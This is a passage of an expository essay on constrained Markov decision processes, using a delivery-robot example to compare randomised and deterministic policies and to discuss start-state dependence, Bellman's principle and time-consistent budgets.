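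Suppose a robot hits a cyclist on B, and the firm's lawyer asks why it was driving fast. The engineer answers that the robot drives fast when a random number is below 0.45, and this time the number was 0.31. If the number had been 0.45 or higher, the robot would have driven slowly past the same cyclist.

Reproducibility is the easiest of these problems to fix. Computers normally generate pseudorandom numbers by applying a formula to a starting value called the seed. If the firm logs the seed and counts the draws, an investigator can replay any of them. Szepesvári accepts this remedy for reproducibility but thinks accountability and explainability remain problems.

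He is right about the single draw. The firm can use a log to prove that the robot followed its policy, but not to explain why this delivery carried the risk and the next one didn't. It can still explain why the probability is 0.45, which is the highest value that keeps the average at one collision in ten deliveries. Whoever set that collision budget is accountable for it, whether or not the policy is randomised.

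Fast driving on B carries a 0.4 risk of collision whether or not the firm uses a coin to choose it, and some people who object to the coin may really be objecting to that risk. A constraint that holds separately on each street addresses their complaint, but a ban on randomising doesn't.

Randomising also makes testing harder. One run is enough to see which action a deterministic policy takes in a given state, but it takes about 400 deliveries on B to distinguish a robot that drives fast 45% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time.

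### One draw for the fleet or one for each delivery

The firm could toss its coin once, on the first morning. With probability 0.45 every robot runs "fast everywhere" from then on, and otherwise every robot runs "fast only on A". The expected cost is 0.45 × 0.21 + 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the expected reward is 8.35. Both are the same as with a separate draw for each delivery, so both arrangements satisfy the expected-cost constraint.

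If the firm draws a policy afresh for each delivery, 1,000 deliveries lead to about 100 collisions, with about a 2% chance of more than 120. If it draws once and keeps that policy, it has a 45% chance of about 210 collisions and a 55% chance of about 10. After that single draw, everyone knows which policy is running. If it is "fast everywhere", the firm is operating a fleet at twice its collision budget, and its only defence is that the draw could have gone the other way, which a regulator is unlikely to accept.

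The same thing can happen by accident. If every robot restarts each morning with the same random seed, they all get the same sequence of numbers, so their draws are no longer independent. The expected cost doesn't change, so checking the average in simulation won't reveal the fault.

The firm could compromise by drawing a policy once for each robot. In a fleet of 200, about 90 robots would run "fast everywhere", or the firm could assign exactly 90 to do so. The fleet's average cost is then 0.1, as long as the dispatcher gives all robots the same mix of deliveries. Each robot is deterministic and easy to test. But the firm would knowingly deploy 90 robots that each exceed the limit, so it would have to argue that the limit applies to the fleet as a whole.

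(In longer episodes, a single draw at the outset and a draw at every visit generally need different probabilities.)

### Limiting the number of draws

The robot can avoid randomising forever by following the other kind of optimal policy from *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, which randomises only a limited amount along any run and then stops randomising. The paper gives an algorithm for computing such policies, but the robot has to keep track of time to follow one.

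As an example with one constraint, suppose the robot again makes deliveries without end, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a total discounted budget of 1, which corresponds to 0.1 per delivery. The stationary optimal policy drives fast on B with probability 0.45 every time. Another optimal policy randomises at most once. It drives fast on B during the first five deliveries, drives fast with probability 0.69 if the sixth is on B, and always drives slowly on B after that.

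A third optimal policy does the reverse. It drives slowly on B during the first seven deliveries, drives fast with probability 0.41 if the eighth is on B, and drives fast everywhere from then on. All three policies have the same discounted reward and discounted cost, but their long-run collision rates per delivery are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.21 respectively.

An engineer who wants few coin tosses should check when the policy takes its risks. If the discount factor reflects a real probability, such as a 10% chance after each delivery that the firm retires the robot, the three policies have the same expected number of collisions. If she chose it for mathematical convenience, the policy that postpones its risk is a bad choice for deployment.

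### What determinism costs

At a budget of 0.1, replacing the randomised policy with a deterministic one reduces the robot's reward by 16%. The loss in reward is zero at a budget of 0.01 and grows to 2.85 just below 0.2, because the randomised policy's reward rises with the budget while the deterministic policy's reward stays the same until the budget reaches 0.2, the cost of the next deterministic policy.

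The loss from switching to a deterministic policy can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy. Szepesvári shows this with two states, left and right, where only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right earns a reward of 1 and gains one safety point. An agent that starts on the left can stay, for no reward and no points, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 and loses a point. The average number of points must not be negative.

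If 51% of starts are on the left, always moving right narrowly violates the constraint, with an average of −0.02. The only feasible deterministic policy is to always stay, which earns 0.49, the least any policy can earn. A randomised policy that moves right with probability 0.96 is feasible and earns 0.98, while the most an agent could earn without the constraint is 1.

In many practical problems, switching to a deterministic policy loses less reward than it does here. With one budget, the optimum randomises in at most one state, so the loss is small if the agent rarely visits that state. Suppose "street B" stands for 50 busy streets, each with 1% of the starts and the same rewards and risks as before. The firm can drive fast on 22 of them and slowly on the other 28. This deterministic policy has an expected cost of 0.098 and earns 8.32, which is 0.03 less than the randomised optimum.

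The coin may still be fairer. Under the 22-street rule, every delivery on those streets carries a collision risk of 0.4, while people on the other 28 face none. With the coin, the risk is 0.18 on every busy street. The deterministic rule is easier to explain in court, but I doubt residents of the 22 streets would prefer it.

### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

If the 50 streets differ in their risks and in the reward from driving fast, choosing the best set of fast streets is the knapsack problem, in which a packer with a weight limit looks for the most valuable selection of items. The problem is NP-hard in general, though computers solve many instances of this size quickly. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, summarises what is known: with one constraint, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, and with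 two or more, even finding a feasible one is. (With one constraint, feasibility is easy to check. One solves the ordinary MDP that minimises the cost and compares the result with the budget.)

Szepesvári proves the two-constraint result by turning the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a classic hard problem about directed graphs, into a question about policies. A directed graph is a set of points joined by one-way links, and the problem is to decide whether some round trip along those links visits every point exactly once.

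1. Each of the *N* points becomes a state, and each road out of a point becomes an action that always leads to the road's other end. A deterministic policy therefore picks one road out of each point.

2. The agent starts at a chosen point and receives 1 every time it leaves that point, including the first time. Nothing else earns anything, and the discount factor is 0.5.

3. If the agent never returns to the start, its total is 1. If it first returns after *m* steps, it repeats the same loop for ever, and its total is 1 + 0.5^*m* + 0.5^(2*m*) + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5^*m*). Each loop length gives a different total. With four points, a loop of two steps gives 4/3, one of three steps gives 8/7 and one of four steps gives 16/15.

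4. Two constraints require the total to be at least 1 / (1 − 0.5^*N*) and at most the same number. A deterministic policy can meet both only if its loop has exactly *N* steps.

5. The agent can't pass through any point twice before it gets back to the start. If it did, it would take the same road out as before and go round a smaller loop for ever. A loop of *N* steps therefore visits all *N* points once.

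A feasible deterministic policy exists exactly when the graph has such a round trip. A fast general method for finding feasible deterministic policies would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The argument doesn't apply to randomised policies because they can average the results of different deterministic policies. In a graph of four points with no full round trip, a policy that follows a two-step loop might give 4/3 and one that never returns gives 1. Choosing the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8 gives 16/15 on average, which meets both constraints. The linear program for randomised policies can find such mixtures efficiently because it doesn't restrict the policy to one road from each point.

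The linear program is useful even to a firm that wants a deterministic policy, because its optimal value is an upper bound on what any feasible deterministic policy can earn. With the 50 identical streets, no such policy can earn more than 0.03 above 8.32.

### Fast approximate answers

McMahan gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if it is allowed to exceed the budgets slightly. It either returns a policy that earns at least as much as the best feasible deterministic policy and exceeds each budget by at most a chosen ε, or correctly reports that no feasible policy exists. This was the first such result for deterministic policies under several expected-cost constraints. An earlier scheme of his handled only one constraint.

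The algorithm gives the agent an artificial budget *b* for its expected cost from the current state onward. When the agent picks an action, it also picks a budget *b*(*s*′) for every state *s*′ it might reach next, subject to

*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*′) ≤ *b*.

If every later choice stays within its own budget, the expected cost of the whole episode stays within the original one. For the robot, a budget of 0.1 before the street is known has to cover half of *b*(A) plus half of *b*(B). Driving fast on A requires *b*(A) = 0.02, which leaves at most 0.18 for *b*(B). Driving fast on B would require 0.4, so the robot drives slowly there.

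Dividing a budget among many possible next states is itself a knapsack problem. McMahan's method goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the running total up to a multiple of a small unit, so only a manageable number of totals remain. A smaller unit gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of constraints, so the method is fast only when there are few.

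The policies it finds are deterministic in a looser sense than the others discussed here. Their actions may depend on the history, and the robot has to track its artificial budget as a second part of the state. The robot can therefore act differently on two visits to the same street corner, although an investigator can explain the difference from the recorded budget.

A firm that can't accept even a small breach could run the algorithm with a budget lower by ε. The resulting policy would meet the real budget, but the guarantee on its reward would be relative to the best deterministic policy for the lower budget. If the robot's budget is 0.2, the best deterministic policy earns 8. With ε = 0.005, the firm would have to set the budget to 0.195, where the best deterministic policy earns 7. Whatever the budget, the algorithm's benchmark is the best deterministic policy, so it doesn't guarantee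 any of the extra reward that requires randomisation.

Simpler heuristics can also work. AlSaqabi's repair step for roadside radio units tries five greedy rules for choosing which hours the units sleep. On five days of traffic counts covering 762,050 vehicles, units following the resulting deterministic schedules used 39.5% less energy than units that never sleep, with 99% of replies on time.

### Letting the environment toss the coin

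A model is atomless if no single state ever has a positive probability. Feinberg and colleagues show that such models have deterministic optimal policies by starting from a randomised optimum and applying a "purification" theorem by Feinberg and Piunovskiy. For any policy in an atomless model, the theorem gives a deterministic stationary policy with exactly the same expected total reward and expected total costs. Because a single policy matches all these totals, the result also holds with several budgets.

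The robot that uses the air temperature to choose when to drive fast on B would need a thermometer of unlimited precision. A real thermometer shows a limited number of readings, so the firm may not be able to hit 45% exactly. But if no reading accounts for more than 1% of the deliveries on B, the firm can get within one percentage point and lose at most 0.03 in reward.

Using the temperature in place of a random number makes the robot's behaviour reproducible but hardly easier to justify. If temperature has nothing to do with collisions, citing a reading of 21.4 degrees explains a collision no better than citing a random number of 0.31. Worse, all the robots in a town read roughly the same temperature, so they would drive fast on B on the same days, which brings back the risk of a single shared draw.

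A variable that affects the danger is a much better choice. If fast driving on B is safer at 6 a.m. than at noon, adding the time of day to the state lets the firm use its budget at the hours when fast driving earns the most reward per collision. The policy may then earn more than 8.35, and "the street is usually empty at that hour" is a reason people can accept.

### Learning with noise and then switching it off

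Robots with continuous actions, such as motor torques, usually learn with random noise, because an agent that never varies its actions may not discover better ones. Engineers often want to remove the noise at deployment. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this affects reward and cost.

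Their algorithm, C-PG, is a policy-gradient method, so it estimates how small changes to a policy's parameters would affect reward and cost, then adjusts the parameters accordingly. It alternates these adjustments with updates to the Lagrange multipliers, and a term of size ω discourages large multipliers. The algorithm can add noise to each action separately, or it can add noise to the policy's parameters once at the start of an episode and follow the resulting deterministic policy to the end.

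Montenegro and colleagues first bound the effect of switching off the noise on the penalised objective, which combines the reward with the priced costs. The change is at most

(1 + Λ) *L* σ √*d*,

where σ is the size of the noise, Λ is the sum of the multipliers, *L* limits how quickly reward and cost can change, and *d* is the number of action dimensions or policy parameters that the noise affects. This requires reward and cost to vary smoothly. The full convergence result also assumes "gradient domination", which says roughly that a policy with a small gradient is already close to the best one, up to a fixed error.

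The final guarantee contains the target accuracy ε, an error from the gradient condition, and four times the bound above with Λ at its largest possible value. When σ and ω shrink in proportion to ε, the number of samples needed grows roughly as ε⁻⁶ in the best case and ε⁻⁸ in the worst. A rival method that directly learns a deterministic policy reportedly needs on the order of ε⁻¹⁸ samples.

The largest possible Λ is proportional to 1/ω, so the last term doesn't shrink if σ and ω shrink together. Consistent with this, Montenegro and colleagues write their bound as a multiple of ε plus a constant. By their formulas, σ would have to shrink as ε² for this term to vanish, and the sample count would then grow as ε⁻⁸ to ε⁻¹⁰. They also concede that the tiny noise levels the theory recommends may be impractical because they slow learning.

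The experiments, with five training runs per comparison, are more encouraging. In a grid world with a cost limit of 0.2, switching off the noise after 3,000 updates of ten episodes each made almost no difference. In a two-dimensional linear control problem with a limit of 0.9, removing the action noise lowered the cost considerably, and the deterministic policies consistently stayed within the limit.

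Montenegro and colleagues tried noise variances from 0.01 to 1 on simulated swimming and hopping robots. The more noise they used in training, the more the cost changed when they removed it, and an intermediate level gave the best deterministic policy. The costs in both tasks measure the energy of the control actions, which noise probably increases, so the tests may favour removing the noise.

Exploration noise also differs from the robot's coin toss because it scatters actions around one intended action, whereas the coin chooses between two distinct ones. Suppose the robot could drive at any speed, with each extra unit of speed adding less reward and more risk than the one before. A steady middle speed would then earn at least as much reward as a coin toss between fast and slow, at no greater risk, so the robot could use a deterministic policy without losing reward. A robot with only two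 speeds doesn't have this option.

A common shortcut is to always take the policy's most probable action in each state. With a budget of 0.1, the robot would drive slowly on B and meet the constraint. With a budget of 0.12, the optimal probability of driving fast is 0.55, so the robot would drive fast every time, and its expected cost would be 0.21, which is over the budget.

The deterministic optimum that C-PG aims for can in general fall short of the randomised one, as the robot example shows. But Montenegro and colleagues assume that the deterministic problem has a saddle point, meaning a deterministic policy and a set of multipliers, neither of which can be improved while the other is fixed. The robot's problem has none. With the multipliers fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimum. If the algorithm can represent such an optimum for the saddle-point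 multipliers, the saddle-point policy earns as much as any feasible randomised policy. The assumption therefore largely excludes problems in which giving up randomness greatly reduces reward. A gap can remain if the algorithm can represent only simple policies, such as linear ones.

### Tasks that need memory as well as chance

A randomised policy sometimes needs to depend on more than the current state. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) studies tasks written in co-safe linear temporal logic, a formal language for goals that a finite stretch of behaviour can fulfil, such as "visit region A, then region B". The agent maximises the probability of completing one task while completing another with at least a required probability. The problem has no discounting, so the theorem that stationary policies suffice doesn't apply.

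The smallest example has five states. The agent wants to reach a goal, and it must visit a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9. Half the time it starts in a state where it can either go to the goal and stay there forever, or search for a checkpoint. Each search succeeds with probability 0.1, and the agent then returns to where it started. The rest of the time it starts in another state, where it must choose between the goal and a checkpoint and can never leave the one it chooses.

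From the first place, the best policy searches until it finds the checkpoint and then goes to the goal, so it always reaches both. The policy needs memory because the agent is in the same state before and after visiting the checkpoint. At the second place, it chooses the checkpoint with probability 0.8 and the goal with probability 0.2. Overall, it visits a checkpoint with probability 0.9 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6.

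Xuan and Wang point out that policies without memory or without randomness do worse, but the losses differ greatly. A deterministic policy with memory has to choose the checkpoint at the second place, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.5. A randomised policy without memory could go to the goal with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise keep searching. It would find the checkpoint first about 99% of the time and, after a small adjustment at the second place, would reach the goal with probability 0.595. Making the per-step probability even smaller brings this closer to 0.6 but lengthens the wait, which the objective doesn't count.

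To find the exact optimum, Xuan and Wang add a record of progress on both tasks to the state. They prove that a policy with three modes is then sufficient. It starts in a mixed mode that balances the two tasks and may randomise. Once it has completed one task, it switches to a deterministic policy for the other. A linear program computes the whole policy.

### Choosing what to run

1. Solve the linear program. If its solution is already deterministic, run it. Under an almost-sure constraint, look for a deterministic policy from the start, since determinism costs nothing there.

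2. Otherwise, find a good deterministic policy within the budget. With one constraint, the cheaper of the two policies that the optimum mixes is a ready candidate. Compare its reward with the linear program's value, and run it if the difference is too small to matter.

3. If the difference does matter, look for a measurable variable that affects the danger, such as the time of day, add it to the state and solve again.

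4. If a large difference remains, ask the people who will have to answer for a harmful draw whether they accept the randomised policy. If they do, draw independently at every decision and log the seeds. Don't make one draw for the whole fleet.

5. If they don't, run the deterministic policy and accept the lower reward.

6. Whatever the choice, recalculate the expected cost of the exact policy that will run, after any rounding or removal of noise.

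## Finding the states from which the constraint does not hold

When the delivery firm recalculates the expected cost of the policy that will run, it gets a single average over all starts. For the robot's best policy, that average is 0.1, exactly the budget. But the expected cost is 0.02 when a delivery starts on street A and 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 when it starts on street B. The firm meets its limit overall, while people on street B face almost twice the collision rate they might expect from that limit.

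### Three different problems

A constraint can "hold only in some states" in three senses, and they need different remedies.

The cost may apply only in some states. If A were a private yard where the firm didn't count collisions, only fast driving on B would use the budget, and the robot could drive fast there half the time. The designer decides which states count when she writes the cost function. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, study a related problem in which the limits apply to being in certain states. In their example, a group of autonomous vehicles searches a disaster area, and safety rules forbid frequent visits to certain regions. At every time step, the probability that a vehicle is in such a region must stay under a ceiling. This is stricter than a limit on total visits, because a low probability at one step can't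 offset a high one at another, but it is still an average over all possible histories up to that step.

A policy may meet the budget on average over the starting states but exceed it from some of them, as the robot's does on B. The robot could meet the budget there by driving slowly, but the average constraint doesn't require it to.

There may also be states from which no policy can meet the budget. Suppose ice raises the collision probability of slow driving on B to 0.15, while fast driving stays at 0.4. B is then outside the feasible set, which is the set of states from which at least one policy can satisfy the constraint. The average constraint can still be met, because driving fast on A and slowly on B gives an average collision probability of 0.085. The best policy under that constraint uses the rest of the budget on B, by driving fast on the ice 12% of the time. By contrast, the agent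 in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) is meant to take the best-performing safe action in every state, or the least unsafe action if none is safe.

Minimising the cost alone, which already told the firm whether any feasible policy exists, also identifies these states, because one run of dynamic programming gives the lowest achievable cost from each state. A state whose lowest cost exceeds the budget is beyond the help of any policy. (Lee and colleagues also sort states into safe and unsafe, but they do it for a particular policy, by comparing its failure probability from each state with a threshold. By that definition B is unsafe under the robot's best policy even without ice.)

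### The best policy depends on where episodes begin

The ice has melted, and business on A grows until 90% of deliveries start there. Driving fast everywhere now has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.058. This is within the budget and earns the maximum reward of 10, so it is the best policy, even though each delivery on B has a 0.4 probability of collision. If deliveries later start equally often on A and B again, the same policy has an expected cost of 0.21.

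If at least 21% of deliveries start on B, the best policy uses the whole budget. The robot then drives fast on B with probability 0.05 + 0.2/β, where β is the share of deliveries that start there.

| Starts on B | Probability of driving fast on B | Cost from B | Average cost | Average cost if starts become even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.058 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
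| 50% | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 or 0.06 |

Each row gives the only optimal choice on B, so no single policy is optimal for all starts. The table also shows that each delivery on B is more dangerous when such deliveries are rarer.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the optimal policy can also depend on where episodes start when later steps count. It raises the discount factor in Szepesvári's example of the left and right states from 0 to 0.25. Moving right loses one safety point, and every later step on the right gains one. If at most two thirds of episodes start on the left, the best policy always moves right. If seven ninths do, the only optimal stationary policy stays on the left with probability 0.5 at each step, and if all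 do, it never moves. By the paper's formulas, this dependence disappears once the discount factor reaches 0.5, because the later points then make up for the lost one and moving right is feasible from everywhere. So a constrained MDP can have a policy that is optimal for every start, but this is not guaranteed.

The best policy can depend on the starting state because states compete for one budget. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) gives an example with limited equipment, including a truck and a forklift, in which two different policies are each uniquely optimal for their own start. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can choose the best action in each state independently. A shared limit removes that independence because the equipment is not part of the state. Adding the equipment to the state restores it, but the number of states grows exponentially with the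 number of items. With ten items that the agent either has or lacks, each original state becomes 1,024 states.

*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) gives dependence on the start state as the reason most of the literature fixes a start state or a start distribution before posing the problem. This makes the mathematics well defined, but a deployed robot may start from states it was not designed for.

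### When the starts shift after deployment

The policy that is optimal when half of the starts are from B has no safety margin, because the optimisation used all of the allowed cost. Its average cost is 0.02 + 0.16β, where β is B's share of starts, so any rise in β above 50% breaks the constraint. A test of the robot's driving would show no fault.

A shift towards A is safe, but the old policy then earns less reward than it could. Tercan and Ozay measure this loss as regret, which is the best value for the new starts minus the value of the policy in use. If the firm keeps its old policy when 90% of starts are on A, it earns 9.67 with an expected cost of 0.036, so its regret is 0.33.

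Regret is misleading when the old policy no longer meets the budget. Suppose the firm designed its robot for a 90% share of starts on A, and the starts then become even. The robot earns 10, while the best feasible policy earns 8.35. Its regret of −1.65 looks like a success, but the robot now collides more often than the budget allows. An operator should therefore recalculate the collision rate first and compare rewards only if the policy is still feasible.

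### States the solution never visits

If every delivery starts on A, both x(B, fast) and x(B, slow) are zero. They contribute nothing to the reward or the cost, so the linear program leaves the robot's behaviour on B undetermined.

Software still has to assign action probabilities at B. If it makes them equal, the robot will drive fast half the time if it starts there, at a cost of 0.2. Rounding error can be worse because it hides the fact that the probabilities are undefined. A numerical solver may return 3 × 10⁻¹² for one action and 10⁻¹² for the other, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, which look like deliberate choices but are noise.

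*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP need not take good actions in states it doesn't visit from the given starting states, but that if every state has a nonzero probability of being the start, an optimal policy is optimal from every state. An easy fix for ordinary MDPs is therefore to give each state a tiny starting probability and solve again.

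With a constraint, this fix makes things worse. If the firm gives B 1% of the starts, the program's solution is to drive fast there every time, because a collision rate of 0.4 on 1% of deliveries hardly affects the average. It's safer to fill unvisited states with the actions of the cost-minimising policy, which the firm has already computed if it checked the feasible set. This gives up no reward, because the policy never reaches those states from the designed starts.

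### Arriving is different from starting

The delivery robot learns its street before it makes any decisions. In longer episodes, however, an agent can reach a state that could also have been its starting state, and the best action there may depend on whether the agent started in that state or reached it later. The standard example is from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and Chong, Miller and Adaska work through its numbers in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011).

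A process starts in state *x*. With probability 0.5 it enters a group of states called chain 1 and never leaves. Otherwise it moves to state *y*, where the controller makes its only decision. Action *a* leads permanently into chain 2, and action *b* leads permanently into chain 3. Chain 1 pays nothing, chain 2 pays $10 per step, and chain 3 pays $20 per step. Some states in each chain are bad. Once in chain 1, the process spends 20% of its time in bad states, and once in chain 3, it spends 10%. The expected long-run share of time in bad states must be at most 12.5%.

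From *x*, choosing *b* gives an expected share of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which breaks the limit, so the controller has to choose *a*. If the process starts in *y*, choosing *b* gives a share of 0.1, which is allowed, and twice the reward. The future from *y* is the same in both cases, but the optimal action is different.

(Chong and colleagues write that the policy choosing *a* is the only feasible one from *x*. If the controller may randomise, this is true only if chain 2 spends exactly 5% of its time in bad states. With any less, the controller could choose *b* some of the time.)

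Haviv objected that this violates Bellman's principle of optimality, the idea behind dynamic programming. Under this principle, a policy that is optimal from one state is also optimal from every state it reaches.

The robot also violates it if each delivery begins at a depot and the robot arrives on A or B with probability 0.5 each. The best policy from the depot drives fast on B with probability 0.45, but a robot that starts on B with the same budget of 0.1 should do so with probability 0.25.

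### A budget that changes on the way

Chong and colleagues reply that Bellman's principle survives if the budget is allowed to change. Suppose the process reaches *y* with probability *q*, and its expected cost is *k* if it ends up elsewhere. In terms of a budget *d*, their result is that the original policy is still optimal from *y* when the budget there is

(*d* − (1 − *q*) *k*) / *q*.

In Haviv's example, the formula gives a limit of (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.05, which is 0.075 below the original limit because the process could have entered chain 1 instead. Action *b* gives 0.1, which exceeds 0.05, so *a* is optimal at *y* after all. For the robot on B, the limit is (0.1 − 0.5 × 0.02) / 0.5 = 0.18, exactly the amount the best policy uses there.

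The proof relies on the Lagrange multiplier λ. Chong and colleagues assume that the policy maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and that λ is zero if the policy uses less than its full budget. They show that the same λ then works in every state the policy can reach, so the equation behind dynamic programming still holds there. But the policy may not be feasible under the old budget, so the budget has to change. For the robot, for instance, λ is 15 both at the depot and on B, and only the budget differs.

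### Squander or save

The changed budget can also be written as *k* + (*d* − *k*)/*q*. The amount that the rest of the policy leaves unused, *d* − *k*, is divided by the probability *q* of reaching *y*, so the budget can be very large if *y* is unlikely to be reached.

Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery. A player wins with a small probability ε and then decides whether to squander the money or save it. If she loses, she decides whether to buy a yacht. The expected share of time she spends broke may be at most 0.3. After a loss, that share is 0.4 if she buys the yacht and 0.2 if she doesn't, so she doesn't buy it. The formula then gives a winner a limit of 0.2 + 0.1/ε, which is 10.2 if one player in a hundred wins. A share of time can't exceed 1, so winning is rare enough here that the constraint doesn't restrict what a winner does.

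According to Chong and colleagues, squandering is optimal when ε is below 1/11. That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The winner's limit is 0.2 + 0.1/ε, and a limit of 1 already permits anything. The limit is 1.3 at ε = 1/11 and falls to 1 at ε = 1/8.

In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) give a version in which squandering always leads to bankruptcy, so 1/8 is the exact threshold for allowing it. They set ε to 0.1, between the two thresholds. A player who squanders a win and saves after a loss has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the limit.

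In this version, whether the player should squander a win also depends on whether she may randomise. Squandering a win raises her reward from 30 to 50 and her risk from 0.05 to 1, a gain of 21 per unit of risk. Overspending after a loss raises her reward from 10 to 20 and her risk from 0.2 to 0.4, a gain of 50 per unit. Overspending after every loss would exceed her risk limit, so her best deterministic policy is to squander every win, which earns 14 on average. If she may randomise, she should save every win and overspend after 64% of losses, which earns 17.75 on average.

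But allowing the robot to randomise doesn't always remove the problem. If few deliveries start on B, the robot still drives fast there every time. Even if fast driving on B always ended in a collision and 8% of deliveries started there, the policy "fast everywhere" would have an average cost of 0.098 and would be optimal.

### Holding every run to the limit

Haviv blamed the form of the constraint and recommended a sample-path constraint, which limits the long-run average almost surely. In his example, each run would have to spend at most 0.125 of its time in bad states. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) had already compared this requirement with the expected-cost constraint. The two are equivalent for certain classes of MDPs, but they lead to different feasible and optimal policies in many nontrivial problems. A sequel, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes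 with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), covers finite models in which runs can settle into separate groups of states. If at least one policy meets the constraint in such a model, then for any margin, however small, some stationary policy meets it and earns within that margin of the best reward.

Under a sample-path constraint, a policy is feasible from *x* only if it is feasible from every state it can reach. A feasible policy therefore can't let a lottery winner squander her money just because she was unlikely to win. It may still let her buy a yacht if her winnings make the purchase safe enough, as they do in another example by Chong and colleagues.

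The drawback is that Haviv's own problem no longer has a feasible policy, because half of all runs enter chain 1 and spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the controller does. Haviv pointed this out but didn't resolve it. Chong and colleagues propose constraining only what the controller's decisions can affect. They drop the limit in chain 1 and keep an expected-cost limit in each of chains 2 and 3. Action *b* is then optimal whether the process starts in *x* or in *y*.

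Whether this is an improvement depends on what the limit is for. With action *b*, the overall expected share of time in bad states is 0.15, above the original limit of 0.125. If that limit was a cap on total harm, such as a factory's emissions, the unavoidable harm in chain 1 counts, and the controller was right to choose *a*. If it was a standard owed separately to the people affected by each chain, choosing *a* because of what might have happened in chain 1 helps nobody. The exemption is also safe only if the controller cannot influence the probability of entering chain 1. If an action in *x* could change that probability, that action would need a limit too.

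The sample-path constraint changes nothing for the delivery firm. A robot that makes deliveries endlessly uses both streets equally often, so its long-run collision rate is 0.1 in almost every run, and its rate on B is still 0.18. Haviv's remedy protects a group of states that some runs enter and never leave, but not a street that every run keeps returning to.

### Replanning and time consistency

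A plan is time consistent if solving the problem again from a later state gives no reason to change it. This matters for controllers that replan. If Haviv's controller replans in *y* with the original budget of 0.125, it switches to *b*, and the whole process exceeds its limit. If the robot replans on B with the original budget of 0.1, it lowers its probability of driving fast from 0.45 to 0.25. Its average cost then falls to 0.06, and its average reward falls from 8.35 to 7.75. So resetting the budget can make a controller violate the constraint or give up reward unnecessarily.

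Chong and colleagues also quote a stricter requirement by Alexander Shapiro, that decisions shouldn't depend on scenarios the planner already knows cannot happen. The robot violates this requirement even if it uses the changed budget of 0.18. Once it is on B, it can no longer end up on A, yet it drives fast 45% of the time only because A is safe.

Other kinds of constraint can produce stranger behaviour. Chow and Pavone describe a planner who must keep the variance of the total cost below 25. The first step costs 0 or 10, each with probability 0.5, and the second step costs at least 10. If the planner always chooses a cost of 10 at the second step, the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is 25, which is too high. She therefore deliberately incurs a cost of 20 at the second step when the first step cost 0, giving up what she saved so that the total is always 20.

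Chow and Pavone make constrained plans time consistent by adding to the state a "risk-to-go", the allowance left from that point on. For expected costs, it works like McMahan's artificial budgets, which the planner divides among the possible next states at each step. A planner who solves the problem again from a later state, with the allowance she assigned to that state, will find that her original plan is still optimal.

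They also give a formula for the allowance, which changes on each move by the policy's expected remaining cost in the new state minus that in the old one. For a robot that goes from the depot to B, the formula gives an allowance of 0.1 + 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.18, which agrees with Chong and colleagues. The formula uses the costs of an optimal policy, which the planner must already have found, so it is more useful for documenting how a finished plan divides its budget than for making the plan.

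The lottery solution that Chow and Pavone present as a demonstration contains a mistake. They report that the best plan saves after a win and after a loss, with an average reward of 12. But their own equation permits an allowance of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. That plan squanders the win and earns 14, so it is better by their own criterion. Time consistency ensures that the winner won't change her plan once she has won, but it doesn't stop her from planning to squander the money before she wins.

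### Testing each start separately

If the firm trusts its model, it can calculate the policy's cost from every state. With discounting, these costs satisfy one linear equation per state:

C(*s*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) C(*s*′) ].

Next to each C(*s*), the firm should write the lowest cost that any policy could achieve from *s*. On B the two numbers are 0.18 and 0, so a better policy could meet the constraint. On the icy street from earlier the lowest cost is 0.15, so no policy can meet the constraint, and the firm has to change the street, the robot or the budget. If a policy uses memory, such as a remaining allowance, *s* has to include that memory.

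If nobody trusts the model, the firm has to run trials, and it should count collisions separately for each starting street. In 1,000 trials split evenly between streets A and B, the robot's best policy leads to about 100 collisions, which suggests that it is right at its limit. But about 10 of those collisions occur in the 500 trials from A and about 90 in the 500 from B, so the policy clearly exceeds the limit on B.

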